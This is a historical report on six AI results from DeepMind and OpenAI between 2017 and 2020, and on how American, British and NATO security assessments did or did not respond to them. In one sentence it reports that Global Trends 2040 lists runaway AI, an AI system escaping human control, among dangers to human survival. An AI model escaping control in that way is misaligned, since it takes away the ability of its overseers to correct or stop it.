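# Prominent AI results that left national security assessments unchanged, 2017–2022

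## The six results and who could use them

Between December 2017 and November 2020, the research laboratories DeepMind, in London, and OpenAI, in San Francisco, announced six results in artificial intelligence that strongly impressed other researchers. Three were programs that learned to play difficult games: DeepMind's AlphaZero and AlphaStar, and OpenAI Five. OpenAI also built GPT-2 and GPT-3, which write text, and DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Governments wrote a good deal about AI in the same years. The United States Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, which delivered its final report in March 2021. Yet the six results appear to have changed little in national security assessments, meaning the threat assessments, defence strategies and commission reports in which governments officially judge threats, technologies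 and priorities.

Explanations differ for why the assessments did not change. Assessors may watch what rival states do, and no rival state had produced any of the six results. Officials may have passed over systems that they could read about but not run. The results may have had no clear military use, or the assessors may have judged them correctly and had no reason to change anything. Another view is that GPT-3 did change American policy, but later, through export controls on advanced chips. All of these explanations depend on basic facts about the systems, such as who built them, in which country, and what people outside the laboratory could do with them.

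| System | First shown | Developer | Owner | Home country | What outsiders could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | DeepMind | Alphabet | United Kingdom | Nothing; a paper and example games |
| AlphaStar | January 2019 | DeepMind | Alphabet | United Kingdom | Nothing; a paper and replays of its games |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | None; a non-profit in control | United States | The smallest version at once, the full model from November 2019 |
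| OpenAI Five | April 2019 (win over the world champions) | OpenAI | None; a non-profit in control | United States | Nothing; four days of public matches against it |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | None; a non-profit in control | United States | The model on OpenAI's servers, for approved users from June 2020 and by open sign-up from November 2021 |
| AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | DeepMind | Alphabet | United Kingdom | The source code and a free database of predictions from July 2021 |

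Half of these results came from a British laboratory owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent company. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, and the service it built around GPT-3 was its first commercial venture, according to ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’*. Outsiders could rarely run these systems on their own inputs. At the end of 2019, GPT-2 was the only one of the systems built by then that the public could download.

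### Games

AI researchers have long used games as tests because games have fixed rules and an undisputed winner. All three game programs used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with a reward for success. They relied to differing degrees on self-play, in which the system improves by playing copies of itself.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that could learn chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and the board game Go from the rules alone. DeepMind had already built AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games. AlphaZero left out the parts that suited only Go. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game but kept the network design and nearly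 all the settings the same.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position and returns two things: a set of probabilities p, one for every possible move, and a single number v, an estimate of how the game will end, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The search then plays out many continuations from that position. It favours moves that the network rates as probable and promising and that it has seldom tried, and it ends with move probabilities of its own, π. AlphaZero picks the moves for both sides from π until the game finishes with a result z. Training then shifts the network's parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside it, so as to shrink the quantity

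l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the network predicts the game's result poorly, and the second when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The last term, weighted by c, keeps the parameters from growing too large. A better network improves the search in the next game, and that search gives the network better training targets. Repeating this cycle takes the program from random moves to superhuman play.

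DeepMind trained AlphaZero using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called tensor processing units or TPUs, to generate games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer chess championship, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the champion shogi program, after less than two. DeepMind then staged matches of 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72. It beat Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and won 60 of 100 Go games against a copy of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and compensated by focusing its search on the more promising lines.

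AlphaZero's generality struck researchers. Chess programs had beaten the best humans for twenty years, but each relied on rules that experts had written for that one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, calls it surprising that one architecture can handle three such different games and credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. *Science* published a fuller account in 2018. DeepMind released a description of the method and some example games but kept the program itself. Volunteers used the description to build Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that uses the same method. As of 2026, textbooks cover AlphaZero, and its match scores interest mainly historians of computer chess.

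After board games, in which both players can see everything, DeepMind took on the video game StarCraft II, in which much of the opponent's army is out of sight. Players gather resources, build an economy and command up to hundreds of units in real time, with roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. In January 2019 a preliminary version of DeepMind's program challenged two of the world's top players, according to DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar*. The post accompanied the full result, which *Nature* published as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues' *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

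Pure self-play did not suit StarCraft, for two reasons. First, a program that starts by acting at random will almost never find the thousands of correct steps that a good strategy takes, so AlphaStar began by learning to imitate people from a public collection of anonymous replays. Imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of human players. Second, strategies form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and a program that plays only its latest self can repeat such a cycle indefinitely without improving.

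Vinyals and colleagues therefore kept a league of past and present players. The main agents trained against everyone in it, most often against those that beat them. The main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to expose their weaknesses, while the league exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. Whenever an exploiter found a weakness, the main agents had to learn to counter it. Twelve agents trained for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs, and the league grew to almost 900 distinct players.

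DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the official server for playing StarCraft against strangers. AlphaStar played under an anonymous account, with limits on how fast it could act and a camera view like a human player's, conditions that a professional player had approved. StarCraft has three races, each with its own units and tactics, and DeepMind had trained one agent for each. The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the game's top league, and above those of 99.8 per cent of ranked players. The test included about 360 games across all stages of training. DeepMind put the replays online, but outsiders could not start a game with AlphaStar at will.

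OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. A match lasts about 45 minutes. The program made a choice every fourth frame, or roughly 20,000 per match, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes the system in full. One network of about 159 million parameters ran in five copies, one for each hero. In training, it played its current self in 80 per cent of games and older versions in the rest, a simpler way than AlphaStar's league to avoid cycling through the same strategies. Because a win comes too late and too rarely to teach the network much, OpenAI also rewarded smaller signs of progress, such as collecting gold or staying alive.

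The training run was enormous for its time. It lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or some 6.7 × 10²² operations. During those ten months, the game's publisher kept changing the rules and the team kept revising the program. Starting afresh after each change was impractical, so the engineers developed methods, which they called surgery, for carrying the old network's skill over into a new one. They did this more than twenty times.

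On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. This was the first time an AI system had defeated the world champions of an esport, though the match used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Because one match is little evidence of how a program copes with opponents who set out to confuse it, Berner and colleagues let the public play against it from 18 to 21 April, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. The percentage is slightly inflated because human teams abandoned 3,140 of the games that it won, some before play had properly begun. Without those games the record is 4,075 wins and 42 losses, or 99.0 per cent.

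The public's closest access to OpenAI Five came in those four days, when teams could play against it but could not run it, inspect it or give it another task. The project had drawn notice outside AI laboratories by June 2018, when Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, praised an earlier version's teamwork on Twitter as a milestone for the field. Berner and colleagues cited the StarCraft work among the recent achievements of reinforcement learning and conceded that its scale had matched or slightly exceeded that of their own.

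Neither program is still in use in 2026, but developers still use the method, reinforcement learning. They now apply it to language models already trained on text, and reward answers that people prefer or that software can verify.

### Language

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and can write and answer questions as a result. OpenAI announced GPT-2, the successor to its GPT model, in the post *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next word from all the words before it. Its training data was 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI had collected by following links that Reddit users had posted and others had voted up.

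GPT-2 learned rudimentary translation, summarisation and question answering without being trained specifically for them. It picked them up because the web is full of translations, summaries and answers, and predicting them well takes some of the ability to produce them. OpenAI tested GPT-2 without training it for each test. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun in an ambiguous sentence refers to, it scored 70.7 per cent. The previous record was 63.7, and people score above 92. On LAMBADA, which requires predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 63.2 per cent, against a record of 59.2 and a human score above 95. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in coherent English. On familiar topics, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

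Out of concern about misuse, OpenAI held back the full model and released smaller versions first. The February version had 124 million parameters (OpenAI first gave the figure as 117 million). A version with 345 million followed in May, and one with 774 million in the summer. Nine months after the announcement, OpenAI published the full model and its code for anyone to download for free. During those months, selected partners had the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10. A centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training could make the model produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

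In its GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI also wrote that governments should do more to monitor the spread of AI technologies and measure how fast their capabilities were advancing. Competitors responded by building their own models, and within a year Nvidia had trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Microsoft's Turing-NLG. GPT-3 was still trained to predict the next word, using 570 gigabytes of text, but developers could set it tasks in a new way. Until then, a developer who wanted a language model to do something new, such as sort reviews into good and bad, collected thousands of worked examples and trained the model further on them. Brown and colleagues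 left GPT-3's parameters unchanged and put the examples, typically 10 to 100, into the text that the model was to continue. For instance, if the text contains a few English phrases with their French translations and then an English phrase alone, the most likely next words are its French translation. The paper called this few-shot learning, or one-shot learning with a single example and zero-shot learning with only an instruction.

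Sums were a convenient test because they can be generated at random. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and under a tenth of five-digit ones. To check whether it had memorised the answers, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3's errors also suggested that it was not reciting memorised answers, since it often failed to carry a one. A smaller version of similar design, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit sums only half the time.

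On 374 analogy questions from the American college entrance exam, GPT-3 scored 65.2 per cent with examples in the prompt and 53.7 per cent without, while the average applicant had scored 57. Brown and colleagues also had it write articles of about 200 words from the headlines of 25 news stories. About 80 Americans then tried to identify the machine-written articles. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accuracy was no higher for a second set of articles of about 500 words. For articles written by a deliberately bad model, accuracy was 86 per cent.

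Many specialists were surprised that GPT-3's new abilities came mostly from its size. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described the effect of the added scale as surprising, since the much smaller GPT-2 had mostly lacked the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Researchers who met to discuss GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. Programmers and writers with early access were "raving" about GPT-3, according to the newsletter item *Generation Text*, and showed off business memos, blog posts and working computer code it had produced.

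Others were less enthusiastic. Within days of the paper's publication, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger who writes about language models, posted a review titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". In August 2020 the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3 had no real understanding of what it wrote. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained on Twitter in July that the hype was "way too much".

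The benchmark tables partly supported the doubters. Given a few examples, GPT-3 beat the best specialised systems on some tests but trailed them on others, including SuperGLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Judged test by test, it was a very expensive model that often came second. Other readers were impressed that one model had attempted all the tests without special training for any of them, and that its average score over 42 benchmarks had risen steadily with each increase in size, the kind of regularity researchers call a scaling law. Their reading proved the better guide to the following years, but it required extrapolating from a trend, which one could reasonably decline to do in the summer of 2020.

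Unlike GPT-2, GPT-3 never became available for download. On 11 June OpenAI (2020) opened a private trial of an API, an interface through which a customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and receives the model's continuation. Applicants had to wait for approval, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the service. The first users included Reddit and, again, the Middlebury Institute. Tens of thousands applied to a separate programme for academics, but OpenAI at first admitted very few. On 22 September OpenAI (2020) licensed the model to Microsoft for use in its own products. OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021. So for about a year and a half after the paper, most people who wanted to judge GPT-3 had to rely on other people's samples.

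Of the three lines of work, language modelling has advanced furthest since. Large models trained to predict text are the mainstream of AI development in 2026, and GPT-3's scores are a record of how well such models performed in 2020.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2020 scientists had worked out about 170,000 structures, while databases held about 180 million amino acid sequences. Predicting a protein's shape from its sequence had been an open problem for about fifty years.

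The field has an unusually strict test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years. Its organisers choose about a hundred proteins whose shapes laboratories have just determined or will soon determine, but have not yet published, so teams can't look up the answers. Teams receive the sequences and submit predictions, which independent scientists compare with the measured shapes. The main score, the global distance test, runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their true positions. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, considers a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory results.

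DeepMind's first AlphaFold beat the other teams in the 2018 contest. AlphaFold 2, its entry for the fourteenth contest in 2020, was a completely new design. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explained how it works. The program learned from the known structures in the public Protein Data Bank, without games or rewards. For a new protein, it first gathers the sequences of related proteins in other species. When two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together across these sequences, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network uses such patterns to describe how each pair of amino acids relates, and it keeps the description geometrically consistent, so that the distances among any three amino acids are possible in real space. A second part of the network then places every amino acid in space, and the program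 refines the result by feeding it back through the network several times.

Few protein structures were known, so Jumper and colleagues also trained on predicted ones. They used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins whose structures nobody had measured, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and the known structures. The training used 128 TPU cores for a few weeks, which DeepMind considered modest compared with the large models of the day.

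DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) announced on 30 November that AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category. About two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions scored above 90, according to CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Jumper and colleagues reported that the backbone of the predicted protein typically lay within 0.96 ångströms of the measured one, less than the width of a carbon atom, whereas the next best of the 146 entries was off by 2.8 ångströms.

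Biologists reacted more warmly to AlphaFold than AI researchers had to any of the other five results. They also had less reason to doubt it, because the contest's organisers, rather than DeepMind, had set the test. Some organisers still worried that DeepMind might have cheated, so Andrei Lupas, an assessor, set an extra problem, a membrane protein from an ancient group of microbes. Lupas later told DeepMind that AlphaFold had let his group solve a structure they had been stuck on for nearly a decade. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who then headed the Royal Society, said that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, a study of one part of the contest, refers to a new standard for modelling proteins.

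At the time of that praise, almost nobody outside DeepMind could use the program. The company was working with a few specialist groups and said it was looking into broader access. In July 2021 it published the paper and the source code together, as Hassabis, its chief executive, recounted a week later in *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*. On 22 July it opened a free database of predicted structures for human proteins (EMBL-EBI, *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures*, 2021). DeepMind runs the database with EMBL-EBI, the European Bioinformatics Institute. A year later the two partners extended it to more than 200 million structures, which Chemistry World described as almost every protein known to science. From then on, biologists could look up a prediction in a web browser without running any software.

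AlphaFold is in daily use in 2026. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used its database, according to FEBS Network's *AlphaFold five years on*, and part of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to protein structure prediction. In March, the database expanded to include predictions of how proteins fit together, according to EMBL-EBI's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold Database* (2026). In 2020, CASP's organisers had singled out this problem as the next frontier. Nvidia and Seoul National University joined the two original partners for the expansion (Instruct-ERIC, *Millions of AI-Predicted Structures Added to AlphaFold Database*, 2026).

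## What official assessments said between 2017 and 2022

Officials rarely explain which pieces of news changed their minds, so this section uses three questions to test whether the six results left assessments unchanged: whether the assessment names or cites the result, whether its judgement of threat, timing or priority differs from that in the previous edition, and whether money, orders or law followed. No single answer is enough, because officials can cite a result in passing and conclude what they would have concluded anyway, and their judgement can change for reasons unrelated to any laboratory's work. A result has changed an assessment only when there is some link to it and also a change, either in the judgement or in what the government did next.

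Intelligence agencies' public threat assessments have no footnotes and seldom mention a company's product, so the absence of GPT-3 from one of them is only weak evidence that GPT-3 did not affect the assessment. Its absence from a commission report with hundreds of notes would be stronger evidence. If a result appeared after a document was written, its absence from that document is not evidence that it was overlooked.

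JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the American government, produced a study of AI for the Pentagon in January 2017, eleven months before AlphaZero. It said that AI in the ordinary sense, especially the training of many-layered neural networks, had become very important to the Pentagon's work. It described artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people do, as a small part of the field that was not advancing rapidly, and advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest. Later assessors mostly kept this division, treating narrow AI as important now and general AI as something that could wait. The generality of two of the six results, AlphaZero and GPT-3, made the division harder to defend.

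### The American threat assessments

The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, normally gives Congress a public statement of worldwide threats each year. In the May 2017 statement, Director Daniel Coats told senators that advances in AI helped the economy but also gave adversaries new military capabilities.

His next statement, Coats (2018), came two months after AlphaZero. *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* gave AI two sentences, in a section that also covered biotechnology, 5G networks, new materials and 3D printing. Coats wrote that the spread of AI was likely to raise new security concerns, that "existing machine learning technology" could automate laborious work such as analysing satellite images and defending computer networks, and that more capable tools would also affect jobs and privacy. He named no AI system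 or country there. According to Coats, his staff closed the text to new information on 8 February 2018, when AlphaZero was already public.

Compared with the 2017 assessment, the 2018 one hardly looks like the turning point described in *How artificial intelligence went from an advantage to a worldwide threat*, an article by the defence trade outlet C4ISRNET. Coats had already linked AI to adversaries' weapons in 2017, and in 2018 he expressed that worry about emerging technology in general. Satellite images were also an old concern. C4ISRNET quoted Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then a senior defence intelligence official, complaining in March 2017 that the military had a greater shortage of ways to process sensor data than of aircraft and drones to carry the sensors. He wanted software to work through the backlog, a need unrelated to game-playing programs.

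The following year's assessment, Coats's *2019 Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2019), made a sharper judgement. It appeared on 29 January 2019 and used information up to 17 January. DeepMind showed AlphaStar between those dates, so only AlphaZero, of the six results, was complete by the cutoff. Coats now wrote of a "global race" to develop AI. He expected the race to speed up the arrival of "highly capable, application-specific AI systems with national security implications". NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019) highlighted this prediction for its military readers. Coats also expected people to trust such systems with more decisions, and warned that interactions between them could cause surprises on the battlefield. He separately predicted that adversaries would use deepfakes (convincing false images, audio and video) in influence campaigns.

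The official judgement changed in 2019. Coats had previously described AI as a spreading technology, and he now described a contest between states. But he did not connect the change to any laboratory's achievement, and his term "application-specific" kept JASON's distinction between narrow and general AI. AlphaZero's generality might have been grounds for objecting to the term, though DeepMind still had to train a separate copy for each game.

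The intelligence chiefs held no open hearing on worldwide threats in 2020, and their office published no assessment that year. Five of the six results appeared between the completion of the 2019 text and the next public edition, in April 2021. By then, Congress had made a yearly report a legal requirement. The 2021 assessment described China as the main challenger to American leadership in emerging technology and said new tools were giving small groups sophisticated capabilities. It listed AI with computing, biotechnology and manufacturing as fields to watch, but mentioned neither GPT-3 nor AlphaFold. The 2022 edition covered technology mainly as part of the threat from China and also mentioned none of the six results.

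Each public assessment gave AI more weight in competition between states, but none described what the systems of 2019 and 2020 could do. By contrast, the same office was calling AI a "defining technology" by March 2026, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

### Defence strategies and a long-range forecast

The Pentagon's strategies are better evidence of spending priorities, since they are meant to guide budgets. In January 2018 the Defense Department published a summary of its new National Defense Strategy, which put competition with China and Russia ahead of terrorism. The summary listed AI alongside technologies such as robotics, hypersonic flight and the analysis of very large datasets, and the department promised to invest widely in military uses of AI, including by quickly adopting commercial breakthroughs. The new priority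 was based on a judgement about rival states, and AlphaZero, made public six weeks earlier, played no part in the argument.

The Pentagon did order and fund work on AI in these years. It started Project Maven in April 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, and in June 2018 it founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread such tools through the armed forces. DARPA, its advanced research agency, announced a programme of more than $2 billion that September. The department published a summary of its first AI strategy on 12 February 2019, two days before OpenAI announced GPT-2. The strategy made the Joint Center the focal point for putting AI to use and based its case on Chinese and Russian investments. By October 2020 the effort had grown enough that Ilachinski (2020) updated his January 2017 report, which was more than 300 pages long, in *Artificial Intelligence*,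 a paper for the defence research organisation CNA. The paper opens with the newest federal and Pentagon investments and the founding of the Joint Center.

This shows that the department took AI seriously before most of the six results existed. It makes the results' influence hard to find, because the spending was already under way for other purposes, such as sorting images and maintaining equipment.

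The next National Defense Strategy appeared in October 2022, the same month as the American export controls on advanced chips and more than two years after GPT-3. The strategy sorted technologies by how the Pentagon should get them. The Pentagon would develop some itself, including directed energy and hypersonics, and would be a "fast-follower" in "trusted artificial intelligence", where commercial firms were leading. This approach fits the record of who had built the six systems, but the strategy does not treat the pace of those companies as a security problem or as a reason to revise any date.

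*Global Trends 2040* (2021) looked further ahead than the other assessments. It came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range analysis for American policymakers. In a short passage on dangers to human survival, the report listed runaway AI alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It described such threats as hard to foresee and unlikely in any given period, but serious enough to prepare for. The report took advanced AI more seriously in this passage than the threat assessments of the time did, but it relied on the general idea of AI escaping control, not on evidence from any existing system.

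### The commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) got its mandate from the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Its fifteen members, nominated by Congress and the executive branch, included technologists, business executives and former officials. Eric Schmidt, formerly chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice-chair. The preface to its final report lists an initial report in July 2019, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, two quarterly memoranda and a set of papers on the pandemic. The commissioners began in the spring of 2019, so GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 both appeared while they were at work. Because they had technical staff and read research papers, NSCAI should have been the official body most likely to change its judgement in response to a laboratory result.

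The commissioners believed that such a result could shake governments. In the second paragraph of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), they wrote that recent breakthroughs, such as a computer beating a human at Go, "shocked other nations into action" but had not produced the same response in the United States. The footnote cites DeepMind's page on the AlphaGo match played in Korea in March 2016, so the one achievement they credited with moving states was older than all six results. The footnote documents only the match, and the commissioners offered no evidence at that point that it caused any government to act. Several pages later they cited China's national AI plan of July 2017, which makes the claim somewhat plausible because the plan came sixteen months after the match. Their criticism of the United States is harsh, since its government had started Maven, the Joint Center and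 the commission itself, but they were comparing scale and thought the American effort far too small.

Under the heading "Age of Deployed AI" in the draft, the commissioners wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems able to write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". The note to that sentence cites the GPT-3 paper, and the sentence fairly summarizes the paper's experiment with news articles. The commissioners did not name the model or OpenAI in the passage, and they used the example to make the point that forecasting is difficult. A second note, to a table of current applications, cites the same paper for text that answers questions, continues a passage or turns a description into computer code. It is cited alongside a *Business Insider* article about a developer who had used OpenAI's model to build websites from plain descriptions.

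The commissioners drew a narrower conclusion from the paper than many specialists did. Two notes before first citing it, they listed the limits of current machine learning systems, which they said learn to solve narrow tasks, do not generalise to related problems and need large amounts of labelled data. This accurately described most AI then in use, but it was a poor fit for GPT-3, a few-shot learner trained on unlabelled text. The commissioners cited this counterexample in their notes but did not revise the general statement.

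The commissioners' draft surveys research frontiers for the coming decade, including teams of people and machines, smaller and more efficient chips, and methods that reduce the need for vast datasets. It also covers hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, citing a paper by Gary Marcus, the critic of GPT-3, among others. The survey does not list making language models larger, although the GPT-3 paper had just shown steady gains from doing so. The commissioners knew that computing power mattered, and noted that its cost was pushing universities out of leading research and that the United States depended on Asian manufacturers for its most advanced chips. But they treated the chips mainly as a supply that an adversary could cut off, and they ranked talent as more essential to AI than hardware, data or algorithms.

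The commissioners then turned to general AI, which the draft defines as the goal of extending AI beyond narrow specialisms. They accepted that success would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security, but forecast that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They still wanted the United States to study the subject and work towards it as a long-term goal, a more supportive position than JASON's 2017 advice to spend modestly. The judgement on timing had scarcely changed in four years. The commissioners gave no source for it, citing only two press articles that listed companies pursuing general AI.

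The final report, two months later, kept much of this. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the chapter that corresponds to the draft's survey, repeats the sentence about human prose word for word with the same citation. It also keeps the heading on more general AI and the section's opening judgement that AI had so far shown "narrow and deep competencies" unlike those of people. It is safest to attribute the estimate of decades to the January draft, since the commissioners could still change the wording before delivery. They used stronger language elsewhere in the final report. The draft had compared AI's position to that of electricity around 1901. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* states that no historical comparison is adequate, including electricity, but keeps the accompanying quotation from Thomas Edison. Nothing in the edit suggests that a new result prompted the change.

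AlphaFold shows how slowly a result could reach such a text. In its row on protein structure prediction, the draft's table of AI's benefits to science cites DeepMind's *Nature* paper of January 2020, which describes the first AlphaFold. Staff were still checking the draft's links in mid-January 2021, more than six weeks after the much stronger AlphaFold 2 became public.

To argue that AI was dangerous, the commissioners used evidence from outside the six projects. In the draft's introduction, they cited Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions against Armenia in 2020, Russian tests of unmanned vehicles in Syria, and Chinese investment in drone swarms. They also cited fake video, self-altering malware and the surveillance of the Uyghurs in China. Armies, police forces or hackers were already using most of these systems.

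In the introduction, the commission also explained why a new laboratory result need not change much. Using AI, the commissioners wrote, "is a slog even after the science is settled". They expected many of the most important effects to come from existing algorithms, "some more than a decade old". They listed old equipment, poor data, rigid organisations and a shortage of trained people as obstacles. On this view, the government's problem was adoption, and a better chess program or text generator did little to solve it. Coats had made a similar assumption in 2018 when he wrote about what existing machine learning could automate. The view was reasonable for the systems that armed forces were then buying, but it left little room for the possibility that AI would become much more capable before organisations had absorbed the older technology.

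The commissioners wanted non-defence federal spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, according to Defense One (2021), and described $40 billion for research and development as a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat. Work warned that the American military could lose its technical advantage within ten years, and Schmidt warned that China was catching up. Safra Catz, a commissioner and the chief executive of Oracle, called the report a "wake-up call". NSCAI reported that Congress had already adopted some of the recommendations in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, and that the executive branch had taken up others.

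It is difficult to tell whether GPT-3 contributed to that advice. NSCAI's *Interim Report* of November 2019, published six months before GPT-3, gave the commissioners' first judgements of where the United States needed to do better and proposed immediate action. In passing the 2021 act, Congress drew on recommendations that NSCAI had issued in instalments since 2019. The notes show a link to GPT-3, but the main changes in judgement and funding were under way before the model appeared. At most, the paper seems to have strengthened the commissioners' belief that the field was moving quickly and unpredictably.

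### Britain and NATO

Britain had a close connection to three of the six results through DeepMind. The British government published its Integrated Review of security, defence and foreign policy in March 2021, less than four months after the AlphaFold 2 announcement. In it, ministers aimed to make the country a science and technology superpower by 2030 and treated technology as a central field of competition between states. In a defence plan published days later, the government promised at least £6.6 billion for research and development over four years and a new centre for defence AI.

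The stated reasons for this large, funded change of priority were the growing weight of science in national power, the ambitions of other states and the value of British research as a whole, rather than the work of any one domestic laboratory. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 took a similarly broad approach, with plans to make the armed forces "AI ready" through better data, skills and purchasing. It presented adoption as the hardest task, as the American commissioners had.

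NATO's first AI strategy, of October 2021, was mostly about conduct. Allied defence ministers agreed principles for responsible use, including that military AI should be lawful, reliable and traceable, and that people should be able to step in or switch a system off. In the published summary, they also committed to protecting AI from interference and speeding up its adoption. They made no forecast that a laboratory result could have confirmed or contradicted. The same week, a group of allies committed to a €1 billion fund for new technologies.

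### Two claims about the record

Between 2017 and 2022 the United States founded a military AI centre, funded a multibillion-dollar research programme and set up a national commission, and Britain and NATO wrote their own AI strategies. Commentators sometimes confuse the claim that officials ignored AI, which is wrong, with the separate claim that these six results did not alter their judgements.

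The commission's language has lent support to the first claim. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work told Americans that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They were pressing for faster action and larger budgets, as commissions usually do, so their complaint that the government was doing too little is poor evidence that it was doing nothing.

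The second claim is much better supported. Official judgements about China, autonomy in weapons and levels of spending did change in these years, but the reasons given in the public texts are rival states, wars, and the difficulty of getting armed forces to use software. GPT-3 is the only one of the six results that appears clearly in a major assessment, where it is an example in a sentence about forecasting.

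| Document | Names or cites one of the six? | Change of judgement | Money, orders or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON study, January 2017 | Written before all six | Starting point: narrow AI important, general AI a modest priority | None traced |
| National Defense Strategy, January 2018 | No | Rival states placed above terrorism; AI one technology among several | Joint AI Center and larger research budgets, for existing uses |
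| Threat assessment, February 2018 (Coats) | No | More on automation and jobs than in 2017 | None traced |
| Threat assessment, January 2019 (Coats) | No; closed before AlphaStar and GPT-2 | A "global race", with more autonomy for machines | None traced |
| Pentagon AI strategy, February 2019 | Argued from Chinese and Russian investment | First of its kind | Central role for the Joint AI Center |
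| Commission draft, January 2021 (NSCAI) | GPT-3, in two notes; the first AlphaFold, in one | More urgency; general AI still "decades away" | Earlier recommendations already in the 2021 defence act |
| Commission final report, March 2021 (NSCAI) | GPT-3, in a note | Same view of current AI, stronger language | Requests for $32 billion a year and more |
| Integrated Review, March 2021, and Defence AI Strategy, June 2022 (UK) | Argued from national power and competition | Technology raised to a central priority | Research budget and a defence AI centre |
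| Global Trends 2040 (2021) | Argued from long-run trends | Runaway AI listed among dangers to human survival | None traced |
| Threat assessments, April 2021 and February 2022 | No | Technology increasingly a matter of China | None traced |
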